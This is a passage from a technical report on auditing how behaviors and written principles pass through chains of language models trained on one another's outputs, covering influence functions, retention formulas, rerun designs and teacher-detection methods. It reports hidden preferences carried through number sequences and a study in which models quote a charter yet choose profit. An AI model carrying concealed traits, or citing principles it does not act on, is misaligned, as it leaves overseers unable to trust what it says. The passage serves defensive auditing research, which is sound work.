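Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, worked out the missing step for a different purpose. They wanted to train a generator to write data that would have a chosen effect on a student, which required the gradient of the student's behavior with respect to the generator's parameters. Text is discrete, so they could not differentiate through it directly. They multiplied each text's influence on the student by the gradient of the generator's log-probability for that text, and summed the products. They proved that, for a student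 trained by plain gradient descent, this sum approximates the true gradient when the student's batches are large and its total training is short.

In one experiment, a generator learned to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the paraphrases produced a QR code in the pattern of its weight changes. The method failed when it saved compute by approximating influence as if the student were trained with plain gradient descent. For a single step, this approximation reduces to the dot product of two gradients. The method worked when the calculation followed Adam, the optimizer used to train the student.

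Combined with the one-stage formula, this result gives a way to work back through a chain of any length. The combination does not come from a published source, and nobody appears to have tested it over two data links. It has four steps:

1. Start with v, the gradient of the behavior with respect to the last model's parameters.
2. For each text x among the n in that model's training data, calculate τ(x) = −(1/n) v · H⁻¹∇ℓ(x). This is the rate at which the behavior changes as the text gets more weight.
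3. Add up τ(x)∇log p(x) over all the texts, where p(x) is the probability the generator gave to x. The sum is the gradient of the final behavior with respect to the generator's parameters.
4. Use that sum as the new v, and repeat with the generator and its own training data.

At a weight link, the auditor computes α(H_fine + α)⁻¹v instead of doing steps 2 and 3. If a model descends from an ancestor through both kinds of link, the auditor adds the two results.

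For example, suppose the last model trained on 1,000 hedging answers, each with a τ of 0.0002 for the model's hedging rate. If removing an upstream document would lower the generator's log-probability of each answer by 0.01, the predicted fall in the hedging rate is 1,000 × 0.0002 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

An auditor can treat an instruction at the start of the chain much like a training example. For each text x, they multiply τ(x) by the difference between the text's log-probability with the instruction and without it, then add up the products. The result is only a rough guide if the instruction changes the generator's answers a lot.

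### What fraction of a small shift passes on

The data link has a simpler form when the generator and student start from the same base model. This derivation is also not taken from published work on language models. Suppose the generator is a distance a from the base along one direction in parameter space. The student starts at the base, trains on a very large amount of the generator's text, and moves a distance s in that direction. Its extra loss from failing to match the generator is about ½F(s − a)², and a penalty for leaving the base adds ½λs².

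F is the Fisher information in that direction, which is the average squared sensitivity of a text's log-probability to a small move. If F is high, even a small shift shows up clearly in the text. If F is zero, the text looks the same whether or not the generator has shifted. The student's total loss is lowest where

F(s − a) + λs = 0

which gives

s = a × F/(F + λ)

The relevant F is the one for the text the developer generates, not the text in which the trait appears. A shift might greatly change answers about animals but barely affect number sequences. A student trained on the numbers would then keep little of the shift.

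A closely related formula does have a published proof. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (Borup and Andersen, 2021) proves it for kernel ridge regression, which fits a weighted combination of features and penalizes large weights with strength λ. When each model trains on the previous one's predictions, every round multiplies the predictions' component in a given direction by d/(d + λ), where d measures how strongly the training inputs express that direction. The paper builds on *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020), which showed that repeated rounds leave the model with fewer and fewer features until the solution collapses to zero.

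If F and λ stay the same at each hop, the factors multiply. The table uses λ = 1 and shows one direction with F = 9, another with F = 1, and a trait that depends equally on both directions.

| Hops | F = 9 | F = 1 | Equal mixture | Mixture's retention in the latest hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 25% | 53% | 76% |
| 5 | 59% | 3.1% | 31% | 87% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% | 17.5% | 90% |

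The mixture's retention per hop rises even though the training stays the same, because the fragile half disappears early and leaves mostly the durable half. Applying the first hop's 70 percent retention to all ten hops would predict 2.8 percent at the end instead of the actual 17.5 percent.

The formula changes if some of the original data is reused at every hop. Borup and Andersen mixed each model's predictions with the original targets and proved that the solution then never decays to zero. If the original targets have a weight of 10 percent, their recursion levels off at about 47 percent in a direction with a factor of 0.9, and at about 9 percent in one with a factor of 0.5. A trait that stops fading could therefore indicate that its source is still in the training data at later hops.

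When the generator and student have different base models, the squared sensitivity in F becomes the product of the two models' sensitivities. These might often agree on ordinary language but be unrelated on random digits, so for digits the products would mostly cancel out and little would pass to the student. This would fit the finding that number lists usually carry preferences only between models with a shared base.

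### How the formula compares with experiments

The owl lineages that Vo and colleagues trained on number sequences also lost less of the trait per hop in later generations. At layer 24, the probe score's average retention per hop rose from 0.955 between generations one and five to 0.985 between generations five and ten. Average retention of owl mentions rose from 0.86 to 0.93. A trait spread over directions with different values of F would produce this pattern.

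The match is weak evidence for the explanation. With only two values of F, retention levels off and the decay becomes exponential, whereas the measured probe scores followed a power law. A wide enough range of values could reproduce a power law, but also almost any other smooth, slowing decline. Vo and colleagues did not measure F, and how often a model mentions owls need not be proportional to the shift in its parameters. A better test would estimate F for many directions in the first student and predict the scores of later generations before training them.

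Feng and colleagues found that penalties often increased the transfer of hidden preferences. This contradicts a literal reading of λ in the formula, which implies that a stronger penalty always lets less of a shift through. In one experiment with direct preference optimization, they varied the coefficient that keeps the student close to its starting model. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the trait in students of every capacity they tested, while students trained at 0.02 hardly acquired it.

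The derivation assumes unlimited text, so it ignores that a penalty can discourage a student from memorizing a small dataset. An auditor therefore can't calculate retention by using the developer's penalty setting as λ. At most, λ represents everything that keeps the student near its base, and the auditor has to estimate it from experiments.

### Sampling noise

A real student trains on a limited number of texts, n, and chance differences among them push it off course. In the simplified model, each hop adds a random error to the shift with variance

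F / [n(F + λ)²]

Later students inherit the errors of earlier ones, reduced by the same factor as the original shift. With F = 9 and λ = 1, the shift falls to 35 percent of its initial size after ten hops, while the standard deviation of the accumulated error grows to 2.15 times that of the error added by a single hop.

Suppose the generator's shift is ten times the error from one hop. After the first hop, the remaining shift is nine times the error and would be obvious in a single student. After ten hops, the remaining shift is only 1.6 times the accumulated error. An auditor who tested one chain could easily conclude that the trait had disappeared, even though about a third of it remained. Averaging over about 31 independent chains, or using 31 times as much text at each hop, would make the shift as clear as it was after the first hop.

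Without a penalty to shrink the inherited errors, the signal stays the same size on average, but the variance of the error grows in proportion to the number of hops. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a similar result from earlier work on fully synthetic chains, in which the error grows without limit if every generation trains on the same number of samples.

### Why information about the origin cannot increase

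If a shift only shrank, an auditor who knew that exactly 35 percent of it remained could divide by 0.35 to recover the original. Noise makes the loss of information permanent, because the auditor can't tell a small remaining signal from random sampling variation.

The data-processing inequality turns this into a general limit. Let O be the origin, B the first student, and C a model trained only on B's outputs. If O can affect C only through B, then

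I(O; C) ≤ I(O; B)

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. Suppose the origin was equally likely to be either of two principles, so that identifying it is worth one bit. If B contains 0.4 bits about which it was, C can't contain more than 0.4, and no test of C can extract more than C contains.

Generating more text from B doesn't get around the limit. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) applies the same inequality to Fisher information and shows that synthetic samples, however many, can't be more informative than the data the generator was trained on.

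The limit applies only when information reaches each stage solely through the stage before it. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls such a process "information-closed" and points out that many real pipelines are not. A verifier, a fixed reference or an outside environment can add information that the generator lacked, but random choices made during training cannot.

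In a chain of models, a side path exists if C's developer also filters the data with the original principle, or if some of the first generator's text reaches C directly. C may then contain more information about the origin than B does. Starting every student from the same base model doesn't create a side path unless the origin also affected that base model.

A trait can grow stronger while information about its origin declines. For example, repeated selection by users can make models that started with very different rates of flattery almost equally flattering. Continual preference optimization could also make a trait that was barely visible in B easy to notice. This doesn't violate the inequality, which limits what the best possible test could find, not what an ordinary test finds.

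### Filters and missing checkpoints

The calculation through generated text assumes the student trains on everything the generator writes. A filter that judges each text separately is fairly easy to include, since a rejected text has no influence on the student. But the auditor still needs the exact filtering rule, because a change in the generator can affect how many texts pass. An estimate based on small, smooth changes would be of little use when the differences are large, as they were between the owl teachers.

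In some filters, whether a text is kept depends on other texts, as with the voting among candidate solutions in X-Coder's pipeline. The auditor would have to model the whole vote or rerun it with and without the solutions in question.

A missing generator is a more basic obstacle. For step 3 of the backward calculation, the auditor needs to know the probability the generator gave to each text and how that probability depends on the generator's parameters. If the developer deleted the checkpoint, or used a commercial model through a service that has since replaced it, the auditor can still calculate which texts influenced the student but can't continue upstream. A newer version of the generator may not be a good substitute, because its training may have changed the trait being traced. The auditor also needs the generator's own training data, which most developers of commercial models don't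 release.

### Non-convex training and random seeds

The one-stage derivation assumes that the loss is convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl, and that training reaches the bottom. A neural network's loss has many valleys and flat stretches, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. H has zero curvature in a flat direction, so it can't be inverted. Damping fixes this, as does replacing H with a related matrix that can't have negative curvature, but Deng and colleagues report that the results can be sensitive to the amount of damping. They also report that examples the model already predicts confidently get low scores because their gradients are near zero, even if those examples taught the model the behavior.

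Unrolled differentiation avoids the assumption that training reached a minimum. It tracks r, the sensitivity of the parameters to giving an example less weight, through every step of training:

r_(t+1) = (I − ηH_t)r_t + ηg_t

Here η is the learning rate, H_t is the curvature at step t, and g_t is the example's contribution to the gradient, which is zero when the example isn't in the batch. If training converges and r stops changing, the equation reduces on average to Hr = g, so r = H⁻¹g, which is the expression in the influence function.

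*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result without assuming a convex loss, though it needs other assumptions, including a suitably shrinking learning rate and convergence to a local minimum. The influence function leaves out movement in flat directions. In a small network trained to predict the strength of concrete, that omission hardly mattered, and late in training the two methods' predictions had a correlation of about 90 percent. It might matter more for a hidden trait, because the student shows the trait on questions quite unlike its training data, but this is a guess.

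The paper's main argument is that an example's influence should be understood as a change in the distribution of possible models, because training twice on the same data with different random seeds gives two different models. In a small regression experiment, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbor changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A method that measured only averages would miss the neighbor's importance.

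Influence functions have a poor record at predicting the effect of removing one example, partly because that effect is much smaller than the sampling noise. Removing one of 10,000 examples shifts a model by something on the order of 1/10,000, while chance differences between samples of that size are on the order of 1/100. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe such comparisons as noisy rather than broken. Predicting the combined effect of a few hundred examples from the same source is more realistic. The conference version of their paper also reports practical uses, including choosing which data to remove when training image classifiers.

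Each training stage adds randomness to the chain through its own seeds, batches and sampled text, so a single influence score applies to the particular generator and student that one run produced. To estimate an upstream example's effect in general, an auditor would train the chain several times, repeat the calculation for each run, and report both the average and the spread.

### Cost

Inverting H exactly takes about 10²⁷ operations for a model with a billion parameters, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of parameters. EK-FAC makes the problem manageable, but the auditor still needs the gradient of every training text. According to Bao and colleagues, computing these gradients takes about as much computation as one pass of training over the dataset. For a data link, the auditor has to compute them twice, once under the student and once under the generator.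 Unrolling takes even more computation. Because of computing limits, Thrush and colleagues used GPT-2 whenever their calculation covered several steps of student training, and covered only one step with larger models.

Working backward lets the calculation handle each model once and score all of that model's training texts together, so the amount of computation grows with the number of hops rather than the number of possible paths through the chain.

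Bao and colleagues save more time by scoring only the texts closest in meaning to the question. This makes sense for facts but not for hidden traits, because a search for texts similar to "What is your favorite animal?" would discard every list of numbers. Scoring a random sample from each batch of generated data is safer. Influence scores can be added together, as Chen and colleagues point out, so an auditor can score a few hundred texts from a batch and scale up the result to estimate the whole batch's influence.

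## Testing whether an original prompt or principle caused a behavior

An influence score predicts how the last model would change if something upstream had been different. To find out directly, an auditor can change the origin and run the whole chain again:

1. Change or remove one prompt or principle, and keep everything else at the origin the same.
2. Have the generator write its entire dataset again, and apply the same filters.
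3. Train the next model on the new dataset, from the same starting weights as before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later hop.
5. Compare the trait in the final model with the trait in final models from reruns with an unchanged origin.

The baseline has to come from reruns of the unchanged chain because each rerun produces a somewhat different model. No published experiment appears to have run this full test over two data links.

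*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal effect as a measurable change in behavior after a controlled change to the data. By this definition, a principle can be one of several causes, and the behavior may persist after the principle is removed. The paper also describes how to save computation within one training run by restarting from the checkpoint just before the data in question. In a chain, the auditor would still have to retrain each later model from the point where affected text first appeared in its training.

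### What deleting data at the last hop misses

Retraining only the last model is much cheaper. Suppose a developer told a generator to "admit it when you are unsure", trained model B on its answers, and then trained model C on B's answers. The auditor could delete every answer that admits uncertainty from C's training data and retrain C. If C then hedges much less, those answers contributed to its hedging, though B might have written some of them without the principle. If C hedges as much as before, the principle could still be the cause, because deletion leaves several paths open:

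| Path from the principle to C | After deletion |
|---|---|
| B's answers that openly admit uncertainty | Removed |
| Slight effects of the principle on B's other answers | Still in C's training data |
| Questions that B wrote or selected | Mostly still in C's training data |
| B's weights, if C started from them | Unchanged |
| Scores from B, if B also judged C's answers | Unchanged |

Deletion also removes the hard questions along with their answers. In a full rerun, a version of B that had never learned from the principle would still answer those questions, perhaps with confident guesses, and C would learn from the guesses. This difference mattered in Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini, where deleting prompts hardly changed two traits but replacing the answers largely removed them.

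Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a similar contrast for abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples of four small models by estimated influence on abstention, then changed the 2.5 percent at one end of the ranking or the other. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the responses raised abstention if the new responses abstained and lowered it if they answered. These changes were larger than those from rewriting random examples.

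If deleting the examples doesn't change the behavior, that is therefore weak evidence that the examples, or the principle behind them, had no effect. Rewriting the responses can't replace rerunning the chain either, because the new responses aren't what the chain would have produced without the principle.

### Checking attribution scores by retraining

*From Behavior to Provenance*, the October 2026 study of tabular models, used retraining to check attribution scores on data with known generating settings. The researchers generated a fixed set of 5,000 small prediction problems, called tasks, and recorded the settings that produced each one. These settings included whether the task had missing values or a "shortcut", a feature that predicts the answer through a spurious correlation.

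They trained a small model, NanoTabPFN, on the tasks and measured its average ROC-AUC on 22 real datasets. ROC-AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. They then scored each task's contribution with four methods: an influence function, two other gradient-based methods called TracIn and TRAK, and a simple comparison of internal representations. To test the scores, they removed the top-scoring tasks and retrained from scratch with the same number of updates, so that a smaller dataset didn't mean less training.

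Removing the 5 percent of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing a random 5 percent lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the lowest-scoring 5 percent raised it by 0.003. The next table compares the four methods. The first two columns give the extra loss from removing a method's top tasks instead of random ones. The last column shows how overrepresented shortcut tasks were among the method's top 5 percent when it was used to explain errors caused by shortcuts.

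| Method | Extra loss, all tasks (10% removed) | Extra loss, shortcut tasks only | Overrepresentation of shortcut tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.008 | 0.030 | 1.60 times |
| TracIn | 0.002 | 0.023 | 1.81 times |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.10 times |
| Representation similarity | −0.005 | −0.002 | 1.00 times |

The influence function was best at finding tasks whose removal mattered, while TracIn was best at finding tasks with the matching setting. Over the full ranking, the scores only modestly separated tasks with a given setting from the rest (ROC-AUC between 0.55 and 0.62). Results for some other pairs of behavior and setting were inconclusive.

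The main result is also less certain than it looks, because the paper gives a spread only for random removal. If the loss of 0.013 comes from a single retrained model, comparing it with four random removals gives a p-value of about 0.09. The abstract's figures for shortcut tasks, 0.043 and 0.016, differ by 0.027 instead of 0.030, though this doesn't affect the ranking of the methods.

The researchers deleted finished tasks, but they did not test the origin of the behavior by changing a generating setting, producing all 5,000 tasks again and retraining. Their results show that particular tasks mattered, but not how the model would differ if the program had never added shortcuts.

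### Following one principle through Constitutional AI

Written principles are harder to isolate than stored settings because training pipelines mix them together. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described the pipeline that many later ones build on. They used a short list of principles, called a constitution, in place of human labels about harm. One principle travels through it as follows:

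1. **Critique.** A model that tries to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as how to hack into a neighbor's wifi. Software draws one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticize its answer under that principle, for example by identifying anything dangerous or illegal.
2. **Revision.** The model rewrites the answer in response to the critique. It then criticizes and revises the new version under another randomly drawn principle, for four revisions in all.
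3. **Fine-tuning.** A pretrained model learns from all four revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
4. **Preference label.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model chooses between them under one of 16 principles, phrased as questions and again drawn at random.
5. **Reward.** A preference model trains on 182,831 of these labels and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness. Its score is the reward in reinforcement learning, which starts from the model in step 3.

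The principle's effects first mix with those of other principles during revision. Any one principle directly guides 1 in 16 revisions, or 6.25 percent. But each revision starts from the previous one, so the principle can also affect later revisions made under other principles. The chance that it has been drawn by the kth revision is 1 − (15/16)^k, which averages 14.7 percent over the four revisions. An auditor who deleted only the revisions labeled with the principle would miss more than half of the revisions it could have affected.

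The preference labels mix principles too, because the feedback model's prompt includes worked examples that use other principles. One principle accounts for about 11,400 labels, or 3.6 percent of the preference model's data. The preference model then combines everything into a single score, which nobody can divide into one part per principle.

The principle also affects the final model in two ways, through the starting weights from step 3 and through the reward. To separate these effects, an auditor could train two versions each of the fine-tuned model and the preference model, one with the principle and one without, and run reinforcement learning on all four combinations. Both preference models should learn from the same pairs of answers, labeled once with the principle and once without it, so that the choice of fine-tuned model doesn't also change the reward.

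Removing a single principle might change very little, even if the idea behind it matters, because other principles may express the same idea. Bai and colleagues describe many of their principles as quite similar, and found that the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the revisions were. An auditor should therefore also try removing a whole group of related principles.

Their paper also describes an informal test of whether the principles caused a behavior. Models trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote the principles to discourage overreacting and accusing the user, and this seemed to improve the answers. They report no measurements, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the new wording.

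More recent constitutions are longer and are used in more stages of training. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the 2022 constitution had fewer than 350 words, and Claude's 2023 constitution included most of the rules that DeepMind had written for its Sparrow chatbot. Some of the 2023 principles therefore originated at DeepMind. Anthropic now trains Claude with synthetic documents that reflect the constitution, demonstrations of good responses to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning. Rerunning the training without one principle would require removing it from every stage that uses it.

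### Experiments that swap the constitution

Several recent experiments change the original text and compare the resulting models. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used four constitutions, one each based on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and one describing an assistant subordinate to humans. The base model, the prompts and the model that revised the answers stayed the same. Each student model trained on 500 helpful answers and 500 safety answers revised under its constitution.

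Over 90 percent of the source model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, and all four students gave far fewer harmful answers. This drop alone would be poor evidence about its origin, because any of the constitutions would discourage harmful answers. So the researchers also asked whether the students agreed with 360 statements typical of different ethical views. The consequentialist students agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones than the deontological students did, even when the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

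The constitution therefore probably affected answers to questions quite unlike the training data. But the paper describes only one trained model for each constitution and dataset, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training. The source model also tended to agree with virtue ethics already, so it is hard to attribute that trait to the virtue constitution.

The most useful questions for such tests are those on which two principles conflict. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 300,000 such questions and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in published specifications. Where a specification is ambiguous, the generator model's interpretation determines what the student learns.

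Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues came closer to a two-hop test in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote 11 constitutions for different personas, such as sarcastic, loving or malicious, and gave each to a teacher model as a prompt. Student models learned to prefer the teacher's answers to their own. Each student then trained on 12,000 reflections and conversations it had written in its new persona.

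To test how well the personas lasted, the researchers had each trained model continue a conversation that the original model had begun in its usual style. A classifier was then used to identify the persona from the reply. Its F1 score (1 is perfect) rose from 0.66–0.84 after the first stage to 0.86–0.95 after the second. The personas became more robust with a second round of generated text, but each model started the second stage with its weights from the first, so the experiment can't show how much would have passed through the text alone.

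Later training can cancel the effect of an origin, but it does not always do so. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about ship dispatchers. In one version the dispatchers followed a charter of seven rules, and in the other they maximized profit. All the models then trained on the same 8,192 decisions, in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and one trained on the profit documents chose profit 92 percent of the time.

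Replacing 164 of the 8,192 decisions with ones that favored profit over the charter cut charter-following from 90 to 13 percent. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, models sometimes quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning and then chose profit. A model's ability to recite a principle is therefore poor evidence that the principle causes its behavior.

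Redundant training data can also hide a cause. When the later decisions openly demonstrated five of the charter's rules, models learned those five fully whether or not they had seen the charter documents. A rerun without the documents would show no effect for those rules, even though the same documents strongly affected behavior when the later decisions were ambiguous. For the two rules the decisions did not demonstrate, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model. A rerun measures a principle's contribution given everything else in the chain, so the result may differ in another chain.

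### Inferring principles from preference data

If no record of the principles exists, an auditor can try to infer them from preference labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) gives a language model pairs of responses, with the preferred one marked, and asks it to propose principles that would explain the preferences. The method then groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how well each predicts the labels, and returns the most predictive ones.

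Inferring principles from preference labels worked well on small datasets where the principles were known. One dataset was labeled to favor cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream, and the inferred principles often closely matched those preferences. In a harder test, Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in a set of human preferences. A model that used the inferred principles agreed with 66 percent of the reversed labels, compared with 27 percent for a model without them.

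A principle that predicts the labels may not be the one that produced them. Some constitutions inferred from ordinary human preferences included a rule to prefer wordy or redundant responses, which the annotators probably never consciously followed. Findeis and colleagues stress that their method shows only correlation and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how serious these problems are. Across three datasets and six sets of models, a language model that followed the inferred principles reproduced only 64.5 percent of new choices, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its choices matched a simple majority vote of the same principles 73 percent of the time, so the result depends heavily on how the principles are combined. When two different models both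 considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favored about 73 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent when the same model was compared with itself.

An auditor should therefore treat an inferred principle as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the chain. The rerun should use the original generator and feedback model where possible, because agreement between models is low and a substitute may interpret the same principle differently.

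### Designing a rerun of a two-hop chain

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether "admit it when you are unsure" caused model C to hedge, in a chain where B and C both started from the same base model. The design needs three groups of complete chains:

- **Original.** The generator gets the original instruction.
- **Changed.** The generator gets a neutral instruction of similar length, such as "answer in complete sentences".
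- **Control.** The generator gets the original instruction again, but the auditor treats these chains as if they were a changed version.

The original and control groups should differ only by chance. A larger difference would point to a fault in the procedure, such as a provider updating a commercial generator partway through. Running the chains in random order helps keep such an update from affecting one group more than the other.

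The neutral version can differ from the original in unintended ways. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) generated one corpus from a constitution and a control corpus about careful work. About a third of the system prompts in the constitutional corpus opened with the label "Deployment context:", and the control corpus had its own stock phrases. Most of these phrases were removed, but the control still had 25 principles instead of 40 because 40 distinct ones could not be found for careful work.

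Each chain needs new random seeds for generating text and for training, at both hops. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation that the first hop adds to C's hedging rate, and σ₂ the standard deviation that the second adds. The total variance for one chain is then σ² = σ₁² + σ₂², if the auditor asks C enough questions to make measurement error negligible. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version needs about

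n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

chains. Suppose σ₁ is 4 percentage points and σ₂ is 3, so σ is 5. The table gives exact figures, which are one or two higher than the formula's. The last column counts both models in every chain, for the original and changed versions only.

| Difference in hedging rate | Chains per version | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6 | 24 |
| 5 points | 17 | 68 |
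| 2 points | 100 | 400 |
| 1 point | 394 | 1,576 |

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the spread, which the auditor can estimate from the original and control chains. In the tabular study, random removals had a standard deviation of 0.004. With that spread, four runs per version would be enough to detect a difference of 0.011, but detecting a difference of 0.002 would take 64.

Training many final students from a single first-hop model would give a misleading result. Suppose the auditor trains one B for each version and 20 copies of C from each B. Treating the 20 copies as independent gives a standard error of about 0.95 points for the difference, but the actual standard error is 5.7 points because all 20 copies inherit the same chance variation from their B. With no true effect, this test would still report a significant difference about three times in four.

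With the numbers above, training two copies of C from each B is more efficient than training one only if B costs at least 3.6 times as much to train as C.

Reusing the same seeds and data order for both versions can reduce the noise, as Luo and colleagues did by fixing the order of the training data. If paired chains had a correlation of 0.5, the auditor would need about half as many chains as without pairing. The benefit probably shrinks with each hop, because once the generators write different text, the same seed no longer leads to similar models.

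The formula also assumes that results form a bell curve around their average, which isn't true of some chains. For example, the filter removed almost all the data from two of the eight identically trained owl teachers. If a quarter of chains failed like this, a sample of six would include no failures about 18 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore report the result of every chain as well as the average.

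Testing 16 principles one at a time would require 17 versions with 17 chains each, or 289 chains. Alternatively, the auditor could include or omit each principle at random in every chain, so that about half the chains contain any given principle. If the effects add up and the analysis accounts for the noise from the other principles, the auditor could test all 16 principles for a 5-point effect with 34 chains. Correcting for 16 tests would raise both totals by about 80 percent. Randomizing each principle separately works less well when similar principles can substitute for one another, as in the 2022 constitution. The auditor would then have to include or omit each group of similar principles together.

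## Combining evidence from several hops into one finding

A finding about a whole chain needs two separate numbers: the confidence that every link exists, and the fraction of the trait that passes along the chain if they all do.

Take a hypothetical chain in which model A's answers trained B, B's trained C, and C's trained D. An auditor is 95 percent confident in the first link because a training record documents it. The other two links depend on comparisons of the models' outputs, and the auditor is 80 and 70 percent confident in them. If the possible errors are independent, the confidence in the whole chain is

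0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.53

Suppose also that a prompt raised A's hedging rate by 40 percentage points, and that the three hops retain 60, 80 and 90 percent of the increase. If the chain is real, the fraction of the increase that reaches D is

0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.43

or about 17 points. Multiplying 53 percent by 17 points gives 9 points, but that is an average over two possible histories. In one, 17 points came through this chain, and in the other, none did. The auditor should therefore report the two numbers separately.

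The 43 percent is also different from the chain's share of D's increase in hedging. If D hedges 30 points more than its base model, the chain accounts for 17 of those points, or 58 percent.

### Estimating the confidence in one link

A tiny p-value shows that a candidate teacher's lead over the others is unlikely to be due to chance in the auditor's choice of prompts. It doesn't show that the candidate is the true teacher, because a wrong candidate can have a real lead if the right one is missing from the pool.

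Error rates from models with known teachers are more useful. Rawat and colleagues tested DistillDetect on such models. They set the threshold without using any students of the teacher in question, as would be normal in a real audit. The method detected the right teacher for 13 of 19 students. With the right teacher removed from the pool, it accepted a wrong one for 5 of 19. If an auditor starts out 50 percent confident that the pool contains the teacher, a positive result raises confidence in the named teacher to 13/(13 + 5), or 72 percent. If the auditor starts at 20 percent, it rises to only 39 percent. These figures are rough because four of the five errors came from students of a single teacher.

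Later training on a second teacher's responses can hide the first teacher from SCOUT. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, SCOUT still found the first teacher for all 18 models after 20 of the 1,000 new responses, but for only 15 after 50, and by the end it did no better than guessing. At that point, a failure to find the first teacher shouldn't lower the auditor's confidence in the link.

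### When the links share an error

Multiplying the confidences for each link assumes that errors in different links are independent. That assumption fails if the auditor used the same candidate pool for several links, because a pool that omits one large developer's models could lead to a wrong answer for all those links.

Suppose the 80 and 70 percent in the example both assume an adequate pool, the chance of that is 75 percent, and both links are wrong otherwise. The confidence in the chain is then

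0.95 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.40

Ignoring the shared flaw gives a combined confidence of 53 percent. Reducing each of the two confidences by a quarter gives 30 percent, which is too low because it counts the same flaw twice.

If the 95, 80 and 70 percent already allow for such flaws, a shared error makes the probability that the whole chain holds higher than their product, because the errors tend to occur together. If we assume nothing about how the errors are related, the confidence in the chain could be anywhere from 45 to 70 percent.

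### Other paths to the same resemblance

A student can resemble a suspected ancestor for at least four reasons. Its developer may have trained it on the ancestor's outputs, or on the outputs of an intermediate teacher that learned from the ancestor. Both models may have learned from a third model or started from its weights. Or the student may have learned from the ancestor's text on public web pages.

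Intermediate steps are easy to miss. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder had transformed some of the code data behind the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, though the documentation for those versions doesn't mention it. In another case, Llama 3 70B rated web pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings selected mathematics pages for SmolLM3, so Llama influenced SmolLM3's training without writing any of those pages.

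Recent models are likely to share ancestors, because developers rely on a few model families. In Adhikesaven and colleagues' dependency graph, Qwen models directly influenced 167 later models and datasets, Llama models 157, DeepSeek models 81 and GPT-4 models 65. An auditor who finds that two recent models are similar should therefore consider a shared ancestor before concluding that one was trained on the other's outputs.

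### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied DistillDetect, which compares a student with an earlier checkpoint, to models whose teachers are unknown.

| Model tested | Reference checkpoint | Highest-ranked candidates |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba, March 2025) | QwQ-32B-Preview (November 2024) | DeepSeek-R1, by a wide margin |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek-MoE-16B (January 2024) | o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, both near the top |
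| GPT-OSS-20B and 120B (OpenAI, August 2025) | GPT-2 XL (2019) | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview |

They warn that the candidates have probably built on one another and call the results a preliminary exploration. Joining the first two rows would give a chain from o1 to R1 to QwQ-32B, but the evidence for each link is weaker than the ranking suggests.

The evidence for QwQ-32B is the strongest of the three. R1 came out between the two QwQ versions, so QwQ-32B could have trained on its outputs, and using the earlier version as the reference excludes anything QwQ had learned before November 2024. But the eight other candidates made for a weak comparison. GPT-OSS-120B and two Claude Opus models came out after QwQ-32B, and none of the remaining five shows users its full reasoning. A model that had learned to write long reasoning from any source might therefore have ranked R1 first. The result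 shows that QwQ became better at predicting R1's text between the two versions. Training on R1's outputs would explain this, but so would training on the outputs of one of R1's students, training on R1's text from the web, or reinforcement learning that led to similar reasoning.

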